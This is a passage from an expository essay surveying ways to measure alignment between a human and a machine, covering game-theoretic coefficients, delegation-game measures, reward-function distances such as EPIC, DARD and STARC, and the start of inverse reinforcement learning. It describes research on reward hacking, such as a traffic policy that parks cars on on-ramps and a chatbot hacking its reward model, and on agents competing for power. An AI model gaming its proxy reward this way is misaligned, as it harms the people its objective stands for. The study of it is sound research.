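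We could fix the units by rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before taking the difference. Every constant-sum game then scores −1, every common-payoff game scores 0, and our prisoner's dilemma scores −0.8 even if we multiply A's payoffs by ten. But outcomes that nobody would choose still affect the result. If H gains an option that makes H lose 100 and A gain 100, H will never take it, yet the original score falls from −4 to −99 and the rescaled one from −0.8 to about −0.99. Kosoy's coefficient does not change, because it considers only how A could have responded to the strategy H actually played.

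### Where correlation goes wrong

Correlation meets Turner's requirement about units, but it gives every cell the same weight. A participant in the discussion of his question offered this game:

| | A plays left | A plays right |
|---|---|---|
| H plays top | 5, 0 | 5, 100 |
| H plays bottom | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |

H always prefers top, and A's best reply to top is right. H then gets 5 and A gets 100, which is each player's highest payoff in the table. Turner's first reaction was that this felt like a perfectly aligned game under standard assumptions about rationality. But the correlation between their payoffs is about −0.005, because it counts the bottom row as much as the top one.

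Weighting the cells by how often the players reach them does not solve the problem. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* calculates the covariance, the numerator of the correlation, for players who choose at random with given probabilities. In its prisoner's dilemma, the covariance is −1 if both players toss fair coins. It is 0 if each player always makes the same choice, because they then reach only one cell and their payoffs don't vary.

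Correlation is also symmetric, so it can't show when A's incentives serve H but H's don't serve A. Suppose H and A each pick the number 1 or 2. H's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and A's payoff is A's number minus H's. Each agent gains by picking 2, but A's choice of 2 also helps H, while H's choice of 2 hurts A. The correlation between their payoffs is 0.

### Does Kosoy's coefficient measure alignment?

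Turner accepted Kosoy's coefficient as an answer to his question. In his view, it measures the alignment of A's impact, meaning how good A's actual choice is for H compared with the best and worst choices A could have made for H.

One critic replied that the coefficient rates the wrong kind of thing, because agents and incentives can be aligned or misaligned, while an outcome can only be good or bad for H. When we call a machine aligned, we usually mean that it would tend to serve H across many situations, but a single choice can score 1 by luck. We could treat everything A ever does as one large game, with A's whole program as its strategy. A high coefficient would then only mean that A's behaviour has high expected utility for H, which we could already say without the formula.

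Kosoy's coefficient does not include A's payoffs. She pointed out that we can include them by assuming that A plays a best response, the strategy that gives A the highest payoff against H's strategy. In a constant-sum game, a best-responding A scores 0 if it can affect H's payoff, because what is best for A is worst for H. In a common-payoff game, it scores 1. But A scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma too, so this version cannot distinguish a game with room for mutual gain from pure conflict.

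If we assume a Nash equilibrium instead, the coefficient can be undefined. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, H shows each side half the time, so H's expected payoff is the same whatever A does, and the formula divides 0 by 0. Kosoy suggested letting A choose after seeing H's strategy. If A sees which side of the coin H has shown, it can win every time, which gives a coefficient of 0.

The coefficient is also undefined in the game with payoffs of 5 and 100, since H gets 5 from playing top whatever A plays. Someone proposed setting the score to 1 in such cases, because A cannot act against H's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined, since we could equally well describe such an A as maximally aligned with H or maximally opposed to H. With a default of 1, a machine could get a perfect score just by having no effect on H's payoff.

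Another participant proposed scoring incentives directly by ranking A's options twice, once by how good they are for H and once by how good they are for A, assuming both times that H chooses second. The score is the similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1. In the number game, A scores 1 with respect to H, and H scores −1 with respect to A. In the prisoner's dilemma, A scores −1, so that game is again at the bottom of the scale.

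The participant also explained why the score should not depend on A's final decision. Suppose A is an AI stronger than H and can steal from H, so that A gains 2 and H loses 10. H does not dare to steal back, because A would retaliate. If H later becomes as strong as A, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma, and under some theories of rational choice, neither would steal. A score based on A's decisions would then rise to full alignment, although A's goals have not changed.

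### How can A be aligned in a game of pure conflict?

In matching pennies, suppose H shows heads and A deliberately shows heads too, so A loses a penny and H wins one. Kosoy's coefficient for A is then 1. A constant-sum game guarantees a coefficient of 0 only if A pursues its own payoff.

Whether such an A is possible depends on what the numbers in the table mean. Game theorists usually take payoffs to be utilities, which already include everything a player cares about. An A that throws the game to please H would then have different payoffs from those in the table, so the two would not be playing matching pennies. If the numbers only count pennies, such an A is possible. Its functional objective is to let H win, and its alignment depends on how it values H's pennies compared with its own.

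Turner took a third view, that a payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player, whether or not the player would choose well. Critics granted that an agent can make mistakes in pursuing what it wants, but they found it hard to see what "wants" means if the agent reliably does the opposite of what it supposedly wants.

### Separating alignment from capability

A low Kosoy coefficient could mean that A has different goals from H or that A is bad at pursuing the same goals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a separate measure for each. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to a machine, and the machines then play against one another. Each person is an H, and their machine is the corresponding A.

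In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the autobahn, reduced to 3 if the other car takes it too, and 2 for taking the beachfront road, reduced to 0 if the other car takes it too. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they get 6 and 2, an average of 4. The average would be 6 only if each could have the autobahn to itself. The totals in the two inequalities above are twice these averages of 3, 4 and 6.

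A passenger can lose out because their car has the wrong goals or pursues the right goals badly, because the cars' goals conflict, or because the cars fail to work together. Sourbut and colleagues define a measure from 0 to 1 for each of these four problems.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A's utility function with that of its own H |
| Individual capability | What A gets for itself with the best and worst it could have got |
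| Collective alignment | Each machine's utility function with the machines' total welfare |
| Collective capability | The machines' average payoff with their worst equilibrium and their best possible average |

To compute individual alignment, first put both utility functions in a standard form. Subtract a baseline from each function, such as its average over all outcomes, and divide by its size, so that functions representing the same preferences become identical. Individual alignment is then

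1 − ½ · (distance between the two standardised functions).

The score equals 1 exactly when the two agents have the same preferences over lotteries, and 0 exactly when their preferences are opposite. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average and use ordinary Euclidean distance. The formula then reduces to 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between H's and A's utilities across outcomes. Research on reward functions covers other ways to choose the distance.

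Unlike positive affine equivalence, this measures degrees of alignment. If H's utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the machine with utilities of 10, 8.9 and 0 scores 0.995, and the one with 10, 1 and 0 scores 0.58.

The formula for individual capability is Kosoy's coefficient with A's own utilities in place of H's. A machine that always picks its best response scores 1, even if its goals are harmful to H.

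Sourbut and colleagues reject computing alignment only over outcomes that the players might reach, because A's capability affects which outcomes it reaches. Two machines with the same goals but different skill would then have different alignment scores. The researchers' four measures are independent, meaning that for any values of three of them, there is a game in which the fourth takes any chosen value from 0 to 1.

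Collective alignment measures how far each machine's goals are from those of an imagined additional agent that cares only about the machines' total welfare. Machines with larger utilities count for more. For our prisoner's dilemma, with the same choice of distance, collective alignment is about 0.08. Unlike individual alignment, it depends on the units of utility. Multiplying A's payoffs by ten raises it to about 0.70, because the total then consists mostly of A's payoffs and so agrees more closely with A's goals.

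In the car example, collective capability is 0 if both cars take the autobahn, which is the only equilibrium, and 1 if they split up. The measure does not specify how they do so, whether by communicating, making binding commitments or following a norm.

### Do the four measures predict how people fare?

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much average welfare the people lose compared with the best they could have had:

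loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r* · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers misaligned machines. Here n is the number of people, mᵢ is the size of person i's utilities, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of that person's machine, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The part in square brackets covers capability and includes the machines' best possible average payoff (w*), their average in the worst Nash equilibrium (w₀), and their average in the worst equilibrium that allows for individual mistakes (w_ε). CC is collective capability, and r* converts the machines' units into the people's. The remainder R allows for conversion rates that differ between pairs.

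That remainder matters because people can miss the highest average welfare even when their machines score perfectly. Suppose two people face the payoffs of our prisoner's dilemma, and each machine has its own person's preferences, but one machine's utilities are ten times as large. If the machines are perfectly capable and maximise their total utility, they choose the outcome worth 0 to one person and 5 to the other. The people average 2.5 when they could have averaged 3. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect scores guarantee only that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. To guarantee the highest average welfare, the machines' utilities must also be in the same proportions as the people's.

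A second result uses collective alignment to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the best possible average and the average if everyone got their favourite outcome. In the car example, collective alignment is about 0.35, so the upper limit is 2.83. The actual gap is 2.

The limits can be too loose to be useful. Suppose H values 101 outcomes at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. A has the same utilities, except that it values H's worst outcome at 101. The correlation is 0.94 and individual alignment is 0.83, but if A alone picks the outcome, it picks the one worth 0 to H. The formula allows a loss of up to 201 here, although H cannot lose more than 100. A high average similarity is weak evidence that the agents agree about the few outcomes a capable A would seek out.

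Sourbut and colleagues tested how the measures relate to welfare in typical games by varying one measure at a time with the other three fixed at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the people's average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The same dependence appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. They considered only strategies without randomness, because no scalable method finds all the approximate equilibria that involve randomness. Random games also leave out the case where training has pushed A towards the outcomes on which it disagrees with H.

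In another experiment, they estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what the machines achieved with what they could have achieved, and machines of fixed skill may never show the alternatives. But the samples included both the person's and the machine's payoffs for each observed outcome, which are usually what we want to find out about a real machine.

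### Similar goals and competition for power

Agents can also conflict over means. If H and A want different things but both need the same van, each has a reason to keep the other away from it. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used simulations to study how similar two agents' goals must be before such conflict disappears.

Harris's simplest world is a grid of three by three cells. H and A each occupy a cell and can pass through one another, so there are 81 joint positions. Each agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each joint position. Harris drew many random pairs of reward functions, controlling the correlation between the two functions in each pair. For each pair, H first learned its best policy while A moved at random. Harris then froze H's policy and let A learn its best policy against it, to represent a machine that learns much faster than people do.

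One definition of an agent's power at a position is the future reward it can expect from there, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. On a grid, a central cell usually gives an agent more power than a corner because more cells are within reach.

When the two agents had identical rewards, their power was identical at every position. H had slightly more power with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than with their places swapped (0.914), because A was better at getting what they both wanted. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between their power was about −0.5. H had less power when A had more options, even though neither agent could block the other's way. The rewards depend on where both agents stand, so when A moves towards a joint position it prefers, it can also move the pair away from one that H prefers.

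Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". To remove it on average in this world, the correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2.

That figure should not be applied to real machines, because it depends on how Harris mixed identical and independent rewards to produce intermediate correlations, and because H never adapts to A, so A dominates by design. He also warns that correlation would be a poor measure of alignment in practice, since A's highest rewards could coincide with H's lowest even when the overall correlation is high, as in the example with 101 outcomes. The simulation does show that agents can compete when their goals are merely independent, not opposed.

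### A score for a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model of public controversy to groups of people and machines that may agree about some things and clash over others. The adapted model divides life into "problem areas" and gives each agent at most one goal in each. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, picked at random, have incompatible goals. Each pair of goals has a conflict value between 0 and 1, which is how likely the two are to be incompatible.

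Each agent also gives each area a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. For each pair of agents, Kierans and colleagues multiply the conflict value by the geometric mean of the two weights (the square root of their product). They average over all pairs in an area, then over all areas.

In one case study by Kierans and colleagues, a shop's recommender system serves a customer and a retailer. The three agents' misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where suggestions save time, and 0.42 for household goods, where the system steers the customer towards impulse purchases. The average is 0.26. The researchers find that these results fit their intuition, but they chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

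With only two agents, there is only one pair to pick. In a single area, the score reduces to

conflict value × √(w_H · w_A),

where w_H and w_A are the two agents' weights. If H is the customer and A is the recommender, the score for household goods is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1), or about 0.70. Including the retailer reduces it to 0.42, although nothing has changed between the customer and the recommender. Two agents with mutually exclusive goals and full weights score 1, while a large population split evenly between the same two goals scores about 0.5, because half the random pairs come from the same camp.

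The score also depends on how the problem is divided into areas. In a second case study, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the eight areas include collisions, red lights and speed. If the car and the pedestrian conflict completely in every area, they score 0.70 on pedestrian collisions alone but only 0.21 across all eight areas, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the others. Kierans and colleagues list how to define problem areas as an open challenge.

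For two agents, someone has to decide how much their goals conflict before the formula can produce a score. The formula is also a poor fit for a machine that is supposed to serve H, because it doesn't count indifference as misalignment. If H gives parcel delivery a weight of 1 and A gives it a weight of 0, their misalignment is 0, the same as if A shared H's goal completely.

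## How can the distance between two reward functions be measured?

The individual alignment score for delegation games requires a distance between two objectives but doesn't specify which distance to use. If H's and A's objectives are reward functions, the obvious method, subtracting one from the other move by move and measuring the difference, can give very misleading results, as a task with three states shows.

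A starts at the depot, where it can wait or drive to a junction. At the junction it can turn back or drive on to the customer, where it stays and earns nothing more. The discount factor is 0.9. H's reward function gives 10 for the move from the junction to the customer and 0 for every other move. The table compares this function with four that A might have. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

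| Reward function | Depot → junction | Junction → depot | Junction → customer | Distance from H's | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | deliver |
| Tenfold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 | deliver |
| Shaped | 9 | −10 | 0 | √281 = 16.8 | deliver |
| Junction bonus | 9 | 0 | 0 | √181 = 13.5 | drive back and forth |
| Reversed | 0 | 0 | −10 | 20 | never deliver |

By this measure, the junction bonus is the closest function to H's, even though A never delivers a parcel under it. The tenfold function leads to exactly the choices H wants, but it is further from H's function than the reversed one is.

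### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every policy's total by ten, so the policies stay in the same order. The shaped function is less obvious, because it gives nothing for the delivery itself. It comes from H's function by potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In this case the junction has a potential of 10 and the other two states have 0. Driving to the junction then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, driving on to the customer earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and turning back earns 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

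| Policy | Total under H's | Total under shaped | Total under junction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Drive back and forth | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) + … = 0 | 9 + 0.81 × 9 + … = 47.4 |

A gains the junction's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, adjusted for the discount, when it leaves. Over a whole trip, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. With the junction bonus, A gains reward for arriving but loses none when it leaves, so it can collect the bonus repeatedly.

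Designers use shaping because frequent rewards make a task easier to learn. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the probabilities of moving between states. They also proved that any other addition to a reward function will, for some rewards and some environment, replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones. A useful distance should therefore be zero when two reward functions differ only by rescaling or shaping, but not when they differ by the junction bonus.

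### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed such a distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They believed it was the first way to evaluate a reward function quantitatively without training a policy on it. Training a policy is slow, and a bad policy may result from the training rather than the reward function. A good result can also mislead, because a policy that serves H in one environment may fail in another, as with the kerbside tags.

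EPIC has two steps. The first is to convert each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping. For rewards that depend only on where a move starts and ends, the canonical form is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M,

where m(s) is the average reward for moves out of s, and M is the average over all moves. Shaping changes these averages by just enough to cancel its effect on R. To take the averages, choose a probability distribution over states and one over actions. Suppose all three states are equally likely. We then need rewards for all nine pairs of states, including four moves that A cannot make, such as jumping from the depot straight to the customer. Let H's function and the junction bonus give 0 for these four.

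For H's function, m is 10/3 at the junction and 0 elsewhere, and M is 10/9. The canonical reward for driving from the junction to the customer is 10 + 0 − 10/3 − 0.9 × 10/9 = 5.67. For the shaped function, m is −11/3 at the junction and 3 elsewhere, and M is 7/9, so the canonical reward for the same move is 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 11/3 − 0.9 × 7/9, which is also 5.67. The two functions' canonical rewards also match for the other eight moves.

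| Move | H's reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both | Canonical form of junction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot → depot | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Depot → junction | 0 | 9 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Depot → customer (impossible) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3.9 |
| Junction → depot | 0 | −10 | −4.33 | 1.8 |
| Junction → junction (impossible) | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.9 |
| Junction → customer | 10 | 0 | 5.67 | −0.9 |
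| Customer → depot (impossible) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Customer → junction (impossible) | 0 | 9 | 2 | −0.9 |
| Customer → customer | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |

The other step takes the Pearson distance between the canonical forms, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. This removes any difference in scale. Computing the correlation requires a "coverage distribution", which sets how much weight each move gets. If all nine moves count equally, the tenfold and shaped functions are at distance 0 from H's reward function, and the reversed function is at distance 1. For the junction bonus, the products of the last two columns sum to 0.9, and the squares in each column sum to 64.67 and 52.38. The correlation is 0.9/√(64.67 × 52.38), or about 0.015, which gives a distance of 0.70.

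Gleave and colleagues prove that if A follows the best policy for its own reward function, H's regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R_H‖ · D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_H‖ is the size of H's reward function, and K is large if the best policies make moves that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The regret therefore shrinks to 0 as the distance does. But the upper limit on regret is loose. For the junction bonus it exceeds 3,000, although H cannot lose more than 9.

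"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. It trains four reward functions on data generated from the true one, using different methods, and then trains policies on each. The table gives each function's EPIC distance from the true one, measured on transitions from a policy that acts at random. Returns closer to 0 are better.

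| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return in the training maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, by state | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, by state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separated the two good reward functions from the two bad ones even in the maze with the moved wall, where a policy trained in the original maze would run into the wall.

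### DARD and the problem of impossible moves

EPIC is designed to include impossible moves, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. This is a weakness when a reward function is learned from data. Suppose A's function matches H's on every move A can make, but gives 10 for the impossible jump from the depot to the customer because no training example covered it. The EPIC distance between the two functions is then 0.49, although both lead to the same behaviour.

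*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD has the same two steps as EPIC but uses a model of the environment, so the averages in the canonical form cover only the states A could reach from s or s′. Shaping still doesn't affect the result. To use DARD, someone must have a model of the environment and expect it to stay accurate.

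In one test, an agent had to cross a space full of bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward function on reward labels, and it led to policies with a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for the true function. Its distance from the true function was 0.028 under DARD and 0.690 under EPIC. In the other test, which used a simulated robot arm called Reacher, EPIC ranked two learned functions in the wrong order. It placed the function learned from preferences slightly closer to the true one than the function learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182), but the preference function's policies had a return of 33 and the label function's had 82. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels. That gap is small for such a large difference in return, so I would trust DARD's ranking here more than the size of its distances.

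DARD also works poorly where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal, because the averaging then leaves mostly noise. Impossible moves can also still affect the result. To put the move from the junction to the customer in canonical form, DARD pairs a place that A could reach from the junction, such as the depot, with one that A could reach from the customer, so the impossible jump from depot to customer can still be included.

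### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. Each metric combines a way to canonicalise the two reward functions, a way to normalise them and a way to measure the distance between the results.

The canonical form must remove differences due to shaping and to what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's outcomes without changing their average. Suppose a shortcut gets A to the customer half the time and back to the depot otherwise. Rewards of 10 for arriving and 0 for failing have the same average as 5 for either outcome. A controls only whether to take the shortcut, so the two schemes rank its policies identically. S′-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for an impossible move, which never contributes to the average.

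One canonicalisation that works is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Fix any policy, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward A can expect from state s if it follows that policy. The canonical reward for an action is then

c = expected value of [R + γ · V(next state)] − V(s),

which is how much better the action is than simply following the fixed policy. For the parcel task, let the fixed policy be to wait at the depot and turn back at the junction. Under H's function V is 0 everywhere, so H's rewards stay as they are. Under the shaped function V is −10 at the junction and 0 elsewhere, which gives:

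- Depot to junction: 9 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = 0.
- Junction to depot: −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0.
- Junction to customer: 0 + 0 − (−10) = 10.

These are H's rewards again. The junction bonus keeps its 9 for reaching the junction, because V is 0 everywhere under it too.

Normalising divides each canonical function by its size, here the square root of the sum of its squared entries. H's function becomes a 1 on the delivery move, and the junction bonus becomes a 1 on the move to the junction. The ordinary distance between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, on a scale from 0 to 2. The tenfold function, the shaped function and the function with the stray 10 for an impossible jump are all at distance 0 from H's function, and the reversed function is at distance 2.

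A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For distances above 0, Skalse and colleagues prove two limits on H's regret. Let J_H(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under H's reward function, and let range_H be the gap between the best and worst totals any policy can earn. If A's reward function ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂) ≤ U · range_H · d,

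where d is the STARC distance and U is a positive constant. So when training moves A from any policy to one that A's reward function ranks higher, H loses at most that share of the range. Neither policy has to be optimal. The lower limit guarantees that for some such pair of policies, H loses at least L · range_H · d, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both guarantees can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

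EPIC and DARD lack these two guarantees. EPIC's upper limit depends on the size of H's reward function, which can be huge even if H's range is tiny, and EPIC can be above 0 for functions that rank all policies identically. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret limit for DARD. Skalse and colleagues also show that DARD can give a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically. In their example, A moves through three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does. The two reward functions give 0 for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones, so every policy is equally good under both.

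### How the three compare in experiments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, using random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between distance and regret.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, same normalisation and distance as EPIC | 0.856 |
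| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values instead of squares | 0.873 |

The choice of normalisation and distance can matter more than the choice of canonical form. EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 when combined with measures based on the single largest entry.

In Reacher, states are continuous and exact computation isn't feasible, so STARC distances were estimated by sampling. The estimated distance from the true reward function was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the reversed function, which should have been 2. It was 1.26 for a function with a second, less valuable target and 1.38 for a random function. The order is right, but an estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent functions is too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

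*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the correlation between STARC's VAL and regret as only marginally tighter than that of EPIC and DARD. The paper concentrates on measures like EPIC and DARD, which scale better to large tasks because they don't require learning or evaluating a policy.

### Does a small distance guarantee a good result?

A small enough STARC distance guarantees that H loses little, but how small it must be depends on U, which can be large. In the earlier example, A shares H's utilities of 0 to 100 for 101 outcomes, except that it values H's worst outcome at 101. This can be treated as a task with a single choice, after which nothing more happens. With a uniformly random fixed policy, VAL just subtracts the average utility, and the STARC distance is √(12/102), or about 0.34. With 10,001 outcomes and the same pattern, the distance is about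 0.035. In both cases A picks H's worst outcome, and H loses the entire range. The guarantee still holds, because U has to be at least 2.9 with 101 outcomes and 29 with 10,001. But H's loss can never exceed the range, so the guarantee is informative only when U times the distance is below 1.

A distance estimated from samples can miss differences in places the samples rarely cover. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to make their own method, EPIC, fail. Mirage matches the true function in PointMaze except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. With samples from an expert policy, which almost never goes near that spot, the EPIC distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance of the true function from itself. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true function. Mixing expert and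 random behaviour raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture happened to reach the spot. A designer who doesn't know where a learned function is wrong can't be sure that the samples will cover the error.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a flawed reward function, or proxy, seems reasonable to its designers because it correlates with the true reward under some familiar kind of behaviour, called the base policy. They define a proxy as correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

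In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on the proxy parks cars on the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves fast while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains over the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

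true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much the policy and the base policy differ in how often they visit each state and action. The result assumes that the policy visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.14. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen. The result suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on χ², an approach tested in five tasks.

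| Task | True reward, base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The proxy was correlated with the true reward in all five tasks, but optimising it alone made things worse every time. The penalised results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer without the true reward function could not have chosen the strength this way.

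### When the machine's objective leaves something out

A proxy can also fail by omitting things the human values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a human values. More of any attribute is better for the human, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The machine is given a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps improving that proxy for as long as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could have gone towards improving the proxy.

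This needn't be a disaster. It becomes one under two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u to the human is compact. In this setting that roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is equivalent to the following: for any proxy of this kind and any level of utility, optimisation eventually brings the human's utility to that level or below, provided the minimum value of some omitted attribute is low enough. This result does not depend on how cleverly the machine optimises.

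An example of my own shows what compactness rules out. Let H value punctuality p and road safety q, with p + q at most 10, and let A's proxy be p alone. If H's utility is p + q, the condition fails, because A can keep trading safety for punctuality one for one without changing H's utility. Now let H's utility be −e^(−p) − e^(−q), so that each attribute matters more when there is less of it. H's best state is 5 of each, with a utility of about −0.01. If neither attribute can go below −5, A raises p to 15 and lowers q to −5, which gives H a utility of about −148. If the floor is −10 instead, H's utility falls to about −22,000.

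"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system that affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of a community. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Optimizing a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each. If the other two fall to 0, the human's utility is about 14.1. In the paper's simulations, the human's utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

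They also prove that the loss disappears if the machine can keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, because any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain for the human. But this requires the machine to preserve attributes that nobody has listed for it.

These results are consistent with the STARC guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation gives each action the weight it has under the base policy, so parking on an on-ramp has almost no effect on it. The version of STARC in the parcel task weights every action in every state equally. Even with equal weights, a correlation of 0.9 between canonical forms would mean a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, which is not small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't require a proxy that omits attributes to be close to the human's utility. STARC also limits H's loss as a share of H's range, and in the example with punctuality and safety,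 the range grows as the floor falls. The worst feasible state has both attributes at the floor and is worth about −297 or −44,000, depending on the floor. H loses about half the range because of A in both cases, although the loss itself is 150 times larger with the lower floor.

### Nobody has written down H's reward function

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require both reward functions, but a human H has no written reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances when a dataset includes the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the true reward function is rarely possible outside benchmarks. In PointMaze and Reacher, researchers had written the true function themselves. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human preferences, and found that enough optimisation could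 hack that model too.

As a fallback, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. They think that if many of these functions cluster together, that cluster is more likely to be right. This is reasonable when the methods make different mistakes. But if every method learned from the depot's records of scanned tags, they could all produce the same wrong function, one that rewards scanning.

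The depot has a written reward function, but a trained A's choices don't depend on it. A distance of 0 between that function and H's would show that the depot's code matches H's reward function, but not that A shares it. To compare the two agents themselves, someone would have to infer both functions, most obviously from what H and A do.

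## Can an agent's objective be inferred from what it says and does?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In principle, we could use it to infer one function for H and another for A, then measure the distance between them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the policy is optimal. It describes the set of all reward functions that would make the policy optimal, and the parcel task shows how large that set can be.

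Suppose A drives from the depot to the junction and on to the customer. Let the rewards be w for waiting at the depot, a for driving to the junction, b for turning back there and c for driving on to the customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's policy earns c from the junction and a + 0.9c from the depot. It is optimal if no single change of move would earn more:

- At the depot: a + 0.9c ≥ w + 0.9(a + 0.9c).
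- At the junction: c ≥ b + 0.9(a + 0.9c).

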